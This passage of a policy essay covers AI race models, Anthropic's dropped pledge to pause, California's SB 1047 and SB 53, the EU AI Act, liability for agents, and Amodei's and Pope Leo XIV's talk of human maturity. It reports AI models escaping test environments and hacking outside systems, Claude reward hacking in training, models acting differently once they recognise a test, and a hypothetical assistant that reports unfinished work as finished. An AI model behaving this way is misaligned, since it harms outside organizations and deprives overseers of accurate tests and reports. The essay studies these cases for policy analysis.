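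The values of *e*, *k* and *a* in the four cases are invented, and nobody knows how to measure them for real companies. The three may also not be independent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would shorten the time available for work on alignment, divert resources from safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it. If so, enmity also lowers *a*, and the formula understates the benefit of goodwill.

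The race in *Racing to the precipice* also happens only once, with one winner, while real companies release new models every few months and watch what the others do. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds, in which careful developers pay for precautions and move more slowly. In this model only the careless developer bears the risk, whereas in *Racing to the precipice* a disaster is equally bad for everyone. Some newer results also point the other way on whether secrecy reduces the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms advance under a shared risk of disaster. If the risk is high enough, the firms do not race forever, but hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. Not knowing a rival's capabilities may therefore make a single race safer but still undermine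 a long truce, since nobody can tell who is breaking it.

Some philosophers and strategists doubt that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), for example, argues that people overestimate the benefits of winning, and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. On this account, some racers have misjudged their own interests, and better arguments might correct that mistake without changing their character or their technology.

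There is a little evidence about how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. Their taste for risk did not fully explain their choices. They responded to the opponent's last move, and those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, roughly as the trailing team does in the model. A laboratory game is far from running a company, but the result suggests that replacing reckless people with cautious ones would remove only part of the problem.

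### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original text, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if they advanced faster than its safety procedures.

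Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also introduces public goals for safety, which the company will grade itself on but does not treat as binding. Finally, it introduces risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

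Part of Anthropic's reasoning could have come from the race model. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026), the company wrote that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

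The model supports this argument only up to a point. If the leader in the race between bitter rivals has a lead of 0.3 and binds itself to full safety, a rival that sees and believes this commitment can win with a safety effort just under 0.7. The rival has no reason to go lower, since it doesn't want a disaster either. The leader loses the race, but the chance of a safe outcome rises from 0.30 to almost 0.70. If the rival doesn't believe the promise and still takes no precautions, it wins and disaster is certain. So one company's restraint can make the world much safer or much more dangerous, depending on whether its rivals notice it, believe it and care about safety.

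Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (2026) provides some evidence that rivals do respond. It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's 2023 policy. Adopting a similar framework is much easier than matching a pause, though, and no company ever tested whether the others would match one.

By the company's account, another reason besides competition was that it often can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Even the most conscientious company would struggle to keep a promise to stop at a threshold it can't detect. The company's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful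 models are available by the time they finish.

Cost and missing knowledge were also reasons. Anthropic found its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse affordable, but says that safeguards for more capable models "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action". Its example is protecting a model from theft by the most capable state hackers, which the research organization RAND calls "currently not possible". In the extended model, *k* has been tolerable so far but may become too high for one company to bear, and *a* is currently close to zero for security against such hackers.

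These difficulties are real, but Anthropic says it recognized when it wrote the first policy that it would probably struggle to provide some later safeguards alone, and it hoped that governments would be helping by then. Governments mostly weren't, and the company withdrew a promise whose hardest part had depended on them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any laboratory's safety promises. This loss of trust is a serious harm in itself, because a promise to hold back works only if rivals believe it.

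### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The share sale raised more than $81 billion, a record, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and that it has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and calls on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, reports that CAIS's charges included the dropped commitments to pause.

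CAIS, a San Francisco nonprofit known for technical safety research, runs a computing cluster for other researchers in the field. Several signatories, including Geoffrey Irving, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Stephen Casper, work on technical AI safety, as does Nate Soares's institute. Yet the charge is entirely about conduct, and the statement does not say that Anthropic's methods are worse than its rivals'. Anthropic's models were among the best behaved on Gray Swan's tests.

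This is not a contradiction, because if nobody can yet control a self-improving AI, racing to build one is reckless however well the company's present models behave. The accusation of bad conduct therefore depends on a claim about the state of the science. But the signatories need not all accept that claim. They include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible, and Thomas Metzinger, who had complained about industry's influence on the European ethics guidelines. They could agree that a company was not living up to its words, even though people with such different views are unlikely to have agreed on a technical diagnosis.

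Amodei had set out the company's general defense before the statement and repeated it in November. He thinks the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, and that Anthropic can improve other companies' choices through a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety methods that others can adopt. It also asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in it. In the extended model this would lower *k*, because the good engineers a precaution attracts partly make up for what the company gives up by taking it. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. On the abandoned commitments, he has argued that the company needed flexibility, according to *Anthropic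 Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the company in front and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In the race model, a larger lead *D* lets the leader take more precautions, but the benefit comes from using the lead that way. If every company tries to get ahead so that it can be careful, they may all speed up without any of them gaining a lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices, and that the best current practices are still far from good enough.

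Soares signed the statement, but in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), which he posted as So8res the day after it came out, he says he has no confident answer to whether someone may build a technology that threatens everyone because they would do it more safely than their competitors. He does think that anyone who does so must "do everything in your power to change the circumstances". Good engineering inside one company can't meet that demand, which also requires more of the company's leaders than honesty and care.

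In September, Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's, whether or not other companies did the same. The other two steps in his plan needed coordination across the industry and between governments. Later that month, six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

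The November essay is unusually exact about how much Anthropic will slow down on its own. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes its promise that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. For the industry as a whole, Amodei proposes an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and he wants an agency with the power to make it substantially longer. Häggström, who thinks Anthropic should stop whatever its rivals do, calculates that if six more generations of models remain before the company loses control, the 14-day waits will delay that moment by 84 days.

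## Regulating uses or regulating models, 2023 to 2026

The agency Amodei wants, which could delay a release, would need a law to authorize it, and that law would have to specify who must comply. Lawmakers tend to write rules for users if they think AI does harm mainly because people misuse it, and for the companies that build it if they think the fault may lie in the system. Americans had a similar long argument about cars.

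### The nut behind the wheel

For the first half of the twentieth century, American road safety policy was mostly about drivers. States licensed them, police fined them and schools taught them, and people joked that the most dangerous part of a car was "the nut behind the wheel". Most crashes do involve a driver's mistake, but doctors and engineers who studied the injuries found that the car itself often killed people once a crash had begun. In a head-on collision, a rigid steering column could crush the driver's chest, whoever had caused the crash.

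The lawyer Ralph Nader brought this argument to the public in his book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). In September 1966 President Lyndon Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which required the federal government to set safety standards for every manufacturer. Early standards required seat belts and steering columns that collapse on impact. On the day he signed the Act, Johnson also signed a law that pressed the states to improve driver education, licensing and roads.

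About 24 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove in 1921, compared with 5.5 in 1966 and 1.1 in 2010. The rate fell by about 3% a year in the 45 years before the 1966 law and by about 3.5% a year in the 44 years after it, so the later fall may not be due to the law. However, the rate had risen slightly in the early 1960s, so the older measures may have been losing their effect.

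Comparing crashes in cars with and without a particular feature gives better evidence. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration used such comparisons to estimate that vehicle safety technology saved about 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. But belts save only the people who wear them, and in the early 1980s only about one American driver in seven wore the belts that manufacturers had to install. Use rose after states began to fine people who didn't buckle up.

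Cars are an imperfect guide to AI. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, complained that many policy proposals ignore "the technical and strategic realities of safely creating powerful AI". Engineers can crash a few cars and learn a good deal about the rest, because cars don't behave differently in tests. Cars also do very little harm before they leave the factory.

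### The case for regulating uses

On May 30, 2023, many leading AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the phrase "from AI" suggests a machine acting on its own and leaves out people who use AI negligently, recklessly or maliciously. They argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do whatever a rogue AI might do, and probably much sooner. They also pointed out that some signatories ran AI companies and stood to gain power from the rules they were asking for.

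The argument works well for harms that somebody intends, such as a cyberattack, but less well for accidents, which nobody intends. Even if the danger from rogue humans comes first, that is only a reason to deal with it first, and accidents may still follow.

Six weeks later, Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the machine learning school fast.ai, turned this view of the danger into a legal principle. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) urged lawmakers to regulate the use of AI, not its development. He argued that a model is a mathematical function that turns numbers into other numbers, and it can't affect anything until someone connects it to a system that acts. He wanted the law to treat AI like other tools and punish people who use it to do harm. He also proposed that anyone who connects an AI to sensitive infrastructure should have to disclose the connection, and that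 governments should secure dangerous equipment such as machines that print DNA.

Howard worried mainly that requiring developers to guarantee safety would concentrate power. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never do harm, so a developer under that requirement could only keep the full model to itself and offer the public a restricted service. The few people with full access would then have an enormous advantage over everyone else, and others would try to steal the model or take control of the company. Both dangers grow as AI becomes more powerful. He thought it safer to share models widely and rely on most people's desire to protect each other.

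This is a serious objection to licensing, but it assumes that whoever holds the full model controls it. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that when they call superintelligence a suicide button. If they are right, sharing the model spreads the danger without giving anyone more power. A legislator who doesn't know how controllable future models will be has reason to fear both that outcome and the new ruling class that Howard warns will form if access is restricted.

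Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued in TIME in August 2024 for regulating the uses of AI. He compared AI to the electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He wrote that it makes more sense to regulate the blender than its motor, and that a motor maker can't guarantee that nobody will use its motors in a bomb. In a statement to the US Senate, Ng added that once regulators know the application, they can say what they want from it, such as safety in a medical device or fairness in lending software.

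But motor makers do have duties. If a motor overheats and starts a fire, its maker is at fault whether the motor was in a blender or a dialysis machine. Ng's comparison shows why a developer shouldn't be held responsible for every misuse of a sound product, but it has little bearing on defective products.

In March 2024, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the most careful version of the argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They argued that people can rarely tell whether a model is safe without knowing where and how it is being used. Their best example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, with only the linked page being malicious. A model that writes the email never sees that page, so it could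 avoid helping criminals only by refusing to write such emails for anybody. Email scanners and lists of bad links are a better defense against phishing.

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same point about biological weapons. Most questions a terrorist would ask are about general biology, so a model that refused them all would be useless to medical researchers. They concluded that the main defenses against misuse have to lie outside the model.

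They wrote mainly about misuse and thought the argument applied "less strongly" to accidents and reward hacking. They also made an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They wrote that developers should morally bear some of the cost of harmful uses because they profit from the good ones, but that the law had no tool to make them. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket rules against either don't help. That seems right, though lawmakers still have to work out which faults belong where.

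### What users cannot fix

Safety engineers have long judged a product in the setting where it is used, which for a self-driving car means the road layout, the speed limits and the weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety. "Upstream" safety concerns properties that a general model keeps in every setting, such as an ability to evade human control.

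A model can cause harm before any customer has it. Howard wrote in 2023 that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity", because a model has to be used before it can hurt anyone. This is hard to defend after the incidents of 2026, in which OpenAI and Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during tests, with no outside user involved. Howard could answer that running a model on a live network is a use. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) replaced his earlier terms with "release" and "deployment", and included deployment inside a company. This is a sensible change, but when a company deploys its own model internally, the developer is also the user, so a rule about uses still binds the developer.

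The other reason is that customers can't inspect or correct a model. Suppose a hospital buys an assistant to schedule operations, and training has taught the assistant to report work as finished when it isn't. The hospital can train its staff, check some of the results and complain, but it can't see what the developer rewarded or retrain the model. The developer can do both, and one correction then reaches every hospital that uses the assistant.

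If the technical framing is correct, however, the developer may not know how to fix the fault either. Ordering a company to make a very capable model reliably safe could then amount to banning the model. Lawmakers who don't want a ban can instead require steps that developers do know how to take, such as testing, recording the results and reporting incidents to the authorities. Nearly all the laws of 2024 to 2026 took this approach.

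People who regard models as mere tools can also accept such duties. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) repeats Samuel's old view that AI systems do nothing unless people tell them to, yet calls alignment a major unsolved problem because people may describe the task wrongly. It recommends dealing with more urgent harms first, partly because AI agents seemed nowhere near doing AI research. That reason was soon out of date, since the 14-day waits that Anthropic promised in November 2026 would serve no purpose if its models could not help with research.

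### California's two bills

The dispute reached the California Legislature in 2024, when Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The bill covered the most expensive models. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down promptly and completely, according to the Legislature's summary. Developers would also have had to assess risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to outside audits, according to an Assembly analysis.

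Both houses passed the bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wrote that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them. This objection is close to Ng's argument. But Newsom also objected that small, specialized models might be as dangerous as large ones, which is a reason to regulate more models rather than none. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and wanted "severe consequences for bad actors".

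Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt. The legislature gave both kinds of cause equal standing, expressing concern about catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", including biological attacks and loss of control (quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

The definitions follow the same pattern. As given in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model will contribute to a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The disaster must also involve the model doing one of the things the law lists, such as giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.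 Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also lists evading the control of its developer or user. The definition covers development as well as use, which settles Howard's question for California.

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it reserves its heavier duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* also requires them to follow it, which makes a formerly voluntary promise legally binding. The obligation is limited, because a company can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. Two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

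The law also covers models that have not been released to customers. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that developers must send their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services. For large developers, this includes summaries of the risk from internal use, normally every three months. All covered developers must protect employees who report serious dangers and must report "critical safety incidents". Under the definition in FindLaw, these include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

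Wiener gave up a lot to get this. Future of Privacy Forum lists the duties before training, the shutdown requirement and the yearly audits among the SB 1047 provisions he dropped. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier draft would have brought audits back in 2030, but the final version omits them. SB 1047 set penalties as a share of a model's training cost, up to 30% for repeated violations. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

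A compute threshold is also a crude way to find dangerous models. Narayanan and Kapoor thought policymakers had chosen 10²⁶ operations "rather arbitrarily". As developers get more out of each operation, a model can fall below the threshold and still be among the most capable in the world.

### Whom the laws bind

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted uses of AI by risk and contained no rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the European Parliament added duties for the developers of such models. France, Germany and Italy resisted these duties in late 2023, arguing that the risk lies in applications and not in the technology. The Act of 2024 kept both the rules for uses and the duties for model developers.

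For high-risk applications such as screening job candidates, the Act binds both the system's developer and the organization that uses it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) lists the user's duties: following the developer's instructions, providing competent human oversight, checking data quality, monitoring the system, keeping records, and suspending the system if risks emerge. These are similar to a driver's duties. Developers of general-purpose models must document their training and testing and inform the companies that build on them. If a model poses "systemic" risks, its developer must also evaluate and reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

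Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The first test of these powers may concern harm that occurred before a model's release. According to a Reuters account of Bloomberg's reporting on December 4, the Commission plans to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI after agents escaped from test environments. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) notes that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests outside the Act, which would mean Europe's rules for developers do not cover the recent incidents.

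In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not require licensing. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. The government can therefore stop a developer without a public standard for what makes a model unsafe, so developers don't know what standard to meet.

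In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates thought it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic conceded that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to change it (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

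| Measure | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Developers of high-risk systems and the organizations that use them | Safety checks before use, then human oversight, monitoring, records and suspension if risks emerge |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers | Documentation and information for companies that build on the model; if risks are systemic, also evaluation, safeguards and incident reports |
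| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for the largest companies | A published safety framework that the company must follow, risk reports, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Formally nobody | Voluntary government access up to 30 days before release |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Developers, if Congress passed it | Evaluations by people who need no license; to block a model, the government would have to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk |

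Only the first of these measures puts duties on ordinary users of AI. Most general laws against fraud, discrimination and hacking already bind users, so the new laws may just cover what existing laws left out. Still, the table shows that the popular form of the responsibility framing, "humans are responsible", gives a legislator little guidance in deciding whom to regulate, because it is equally true of the developer, the hospital and the fraudster.

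### Who answers for an agent

The division between uses and models is hardest to maintain for agents, which are AI systems that act on their own toward a goal. Reed and colleagues explain that a user sets the goal but leaves the agent to choose the means. Suppose a software firm builds an agent on a large company's model, and a small rental company tells the agent to keep its apartments full. Although nobody asked it to discriminate, the agent finds that apartments stay full longer if it answers families with children slowly, because they move out sooner.

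In this example, the developer knows that its models take shortcuts but not that anyone is using one to choose tenants. The software firm adapted the model without fully understanding it, and the rental company knows the housing laws but not how the model behaves. Reed and colleagues argue that regulation normally assumes one party has both knowledge of the risk and control over it, and here nobody has both. This is a case of Matthias's responsibility gap in which three companies share one model.

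European data protection authorities have mostly refused to let organizations use the gap as an excuse. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities for suspected fraud. The tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch regulator rejected this argument because the tax authority had chosen to deploy the system and act on its results.

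That rule is simple, and it gives users a reason to be careful about what they buy. But it can punish a company for a fault it had no way to discover, while the developer that could have found the fault pays nothing. Reed and colleagues would keep the user mainly responsible and add duties for the others according to how much each contributed, knew and could have prevented. Microsoft, which sells AI to such users, funded their work, and their proposal would suit the company fairly well. The proposal would still require more of developers than a rule that binds only users.

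A revised European directive, due to apply to products sold after December 9, 2026, instead treats software as a product. People injured by defective software will be able to claim compensation from its maker without proving carelessness. They will still have to show that the software was defective, which may be difficult when an agent doesn't always behave the same way.

Reed and colleagues also point out that responsibility can discourage people from looking for problems, because an organization that monitors its system closely collects evidence against itself, while one that barely monitors can plead ignorance. California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident has this weakness because it runs from discovery. The false tip in Philadelphia would not have counted as a critical incident, since nobody was hurt. Even if it had, Anthropic would have met the deadline, because it told the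 police within ten days of finding the tip, and the ten weeks before the discovery, when nobody looked, would not have counted.

### New names for the safety institutes

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in 2023 to test advanced models. In February 2025 the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. These changes suggest a shift toward the misuse of AI by people, but the institute still works on risks from the models themselves. In July 2025 it announced a fund of about £15 million for alignment research, and it has continued to test whether models try to escape human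 control.

The United States went further in June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center still tests models through voluntary agreements with companies, but its stated priorities became demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, the capabilities of foreign systems, and resistance to burdensome foreign rules. Eight months before the change, in his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had cited the institute's coming guidance as an example of work on AI risk "rooted in science and fact".

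### Whether the framing shaped the law

Studies of policy documents give only modest support to the idea that lawmakers adopt a view of what causes AI risk and then write a law to fit it.

*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared the risks in reports by AI committees in 18 American states with those in a database drawn from 65 research documents. AI pursuing its own goals against human ones appeared in 48% of the research documents but in none of the state reports. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appeared in 57% of the research documents and 16% of the state reports. The state reports more often mentioned systems that work worse for some groups of people, which appeared in half of them and in 17% of the research documents.

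Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair, because the database consists of works written to classify risks, while the committees also had to consider jobs and schools. The committees' remedies are more revealing, since one of the most common was AI literacy for students, workers and the public, which addresses how people use AI rather than how it is built. The committees also called for broad participation but heard mostly from industry and government. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside contributors came from companies and three from civic groups.

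California's SB 53 suggests that these reports did not determine the laws. The state's 2023 report is one of the 18 that did not mention AI pursuing its own goals, yet two years later the state had a law about loss of control. In between, Newsom had set up a working group on frontier models, and SB 53 adopted parts of the group's recommendations. The group's report may therefore have influenced the law, but specialists wrote it after a veto had made a new bill necessary.

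Other researchers have argued that stories have more power. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare a text by Yudkowsky's institute, a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen and a statement by critics of the AI industry. They argue that each makes the future seem settled and so narrows the policies that people consider. Comparing one text per camp can show how the stories differ, but not whether any legislator acted on them. Oldenburg and Papyshev also describe the AI Act as a law about present harms, informed by the critics. That description fits the Act's first draft better than its final version, whose preamble mentions problems of control and "alignment with human intent".

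California's SB 1047 and SB 53 are a useful comparison because they had the same author, went to the same governor and responded to the same fear of catastrophe. SB 53 is, if anything, more explicit about malfunctions and deceptive models. But SB 1047 would have required shutdown capabilities and audits, while SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Since the bills' account of the risk did not become milder, opposition from companies and the governor's veto of SB 1047 better explain the lighter duties.

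Politics can also influence the framing. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, combined a survey of 129 state legislators with case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. They found that advocates often described the problem in a way that suited the political conditions. Presenting an AI bill as a matter of policing or race, for example, could provoke an existing dispute between the parties, so advocates looked for a policy area where both parties might agree. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". Only about 2% of the invited legislators took part in the survey, and the case studies covered only bills that had passed, so the research may have missed cases where the tactic failed.

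A person who picks a framing in this way already knows what law they want. Researchers can rarely tell from documents alone whether someone has done this, because a sincere diagnosis and a convenient one read the same. They can avoid this problem by randomly assigning the framing people see, as some have done with state legislators.

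## Why religious leaders and company heads speak of human maturity

The head of an AI company and the head of the Catholic Church describe the danger of AI in much the same way, for reasons less obvious than those of advocates who choose a framing to help pass a bill. In January 2026 Dario Amodei asked in a long essay whether humanity has the maturity to handle AI. In May Pope Leo XIV issued an encyclical, a formal letter of Church teaching, that warned against technical progress without moral progress. Both men knew about the technical problem. Amodei put it first on his list of risks, and Leo wrote that even the people who design AI systems understand them only in part.

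### Amodei's five risks

Amodei begins *The Adolescence of Technology* with a scene from the film version of Carl Sagan's *Contact*. An astronomer who may soon meet aliens wants to ask them how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. Amodei thinks humanity has reached that stage, and he finds it unclear whether our "social, political, and technological systems possess the maturity" for the power we are about to get. Near the end, he writes that survival "will depend on our character and our determination as a species".

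On their own, those passages suggest that Amodei firmly believes in the responsibility framing, but the rest of the essay is different. He asks the reader to imagine that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appear somewhere in the world around 2027, and to assess them as a national security adviser would. He calls them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and lists five things to worry about. As he moves down the list, he supposes that people have solved the earlier problems, so most of the essay resembles the thought experiment in which engineers can make any system do exactly what its owner wants.

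| Risk | Does the AI do what its owner or user wants? | Amodei's main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts against people on its own | No | Better training, tools for looking inside models, monitoring, laws that require disclosure |
| Individuals use AI to kill on a large scale | Yes | Filters on models, disclosure laws and perhaps stricter ones, better defenses against epidemics |
| Governments or companies use AI to seize power | Yes | No advanced chips for China's government, AI for the defense of democracies, limits on surveillance and propaganda, scrutiny of AI companies |
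| AI displaces workers and concentrates wealth | Yes | Better data, help for employees, philanthropy, taxes |
| Rapid progress has unforeseen side effects | Mostly | Help from trustworthy AI |

Misalignment is one of the five risks Amodei discusses, although he covers it at length. The other four depend less on character than his opening suggests. For example, AI can put people out of work without anyone behaving badly, and taxation, his largest remedy for that, works whether or not billionaires are generous.

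Amodei's example of misalignment fits the technical framing better than almost anything in the older literature. In one experiment, Anthropic trained Claude in environments where it was possible to cheat, and told it not to. Claude cheated anyway and then began to misbehave in other ways. Amodei interprets this as the model concluding that it was a "bad person" and acting accordingly. The researchers solved the problem by instead asking Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would help them understand the environments.

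A conscientious teacher would have told the model not to cheat, but that instruction caused the damage. Greater maturity would not have helped anyone predict this, and researchers had to discover it by experiment. Testing has a similar difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognized that it was being tested, and when researchers altered another model's internal workings so that it treated a test as real, it behaved worse. Even a careful and honest company can therefore get a misleading result when it tests a model before release.

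Amodei does not accept the strongest version of the technical case, which holds that training will inevitably make AI seek power. He thinks its proponents mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof, and in his experience, neat predictions about how AI will behave often turn out wrong. He makes a less theoretical argument that models develop many strange behaviors for many reasons, and that some of these will be both persistent and destructive. Whatever the developer's motives, a model might absorb the idea of rebellion from science fiction, for instance, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it has to eliminate the other players.

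Amodei also uses the word "character" for Claude. Anthropic trains Claude on a document of values called a constitution, and encourages the model to think of itself as an ethical person. Amodei compares the document to a letter from a dead parent, sealed until the child grows up. He describes this engineering method in moral language because he believes that training a model's general character works better than giving it a long list of rules. He writes that the future depends on the character of our species, but much of his hope for avoiding misalignment rests on Claude's character.

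Amodei's talk of maturity fits poorly with his claims that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable", and that its creation was probably inevitable once people had invented the transistor. If he is right, humanity's test of character leaves out the decision that Jonas and Joy thought mattered most, whether to build the technology at all. Greene and colleagues had found the same assumption of inevitability in the ethics statements of the 2010s. In January Amodei allowed only for a slight slowdown, which democracies could risk if they denied chips to their rivals. By September he was calling for slower progress, so he evidently came to think that people had more choice than he had suggested.

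### What Leo wrote

Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity") on May 15, 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial labor, and presented it ten days later, according to the Vatican's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Two chapters on the Church's social teaching come before the one on technology. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's paragraph-by-paragraph summary in *RTMH*, Leo argues in paragraph 93 that new powers can do good or harm, and will do harm if people pursue only efficiency and profit, and in paragraph 94 that technical progress without moral progress will turn against us. Guardini made the same argument earlier, and in Hardin's terms it means that the problem has no technical solution.

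Leo also concedes a point to the technical framing. In paragraph 98 he writes that everyone, including the designers of AI systems, has "only a limited understanding of their actual functioning". He says developers "cultivate" these systems more than they build them, because they set up a framework in which the intelligence grows and do not design every detail. He asks for more scientific research as well as moral and spiritual judgment.

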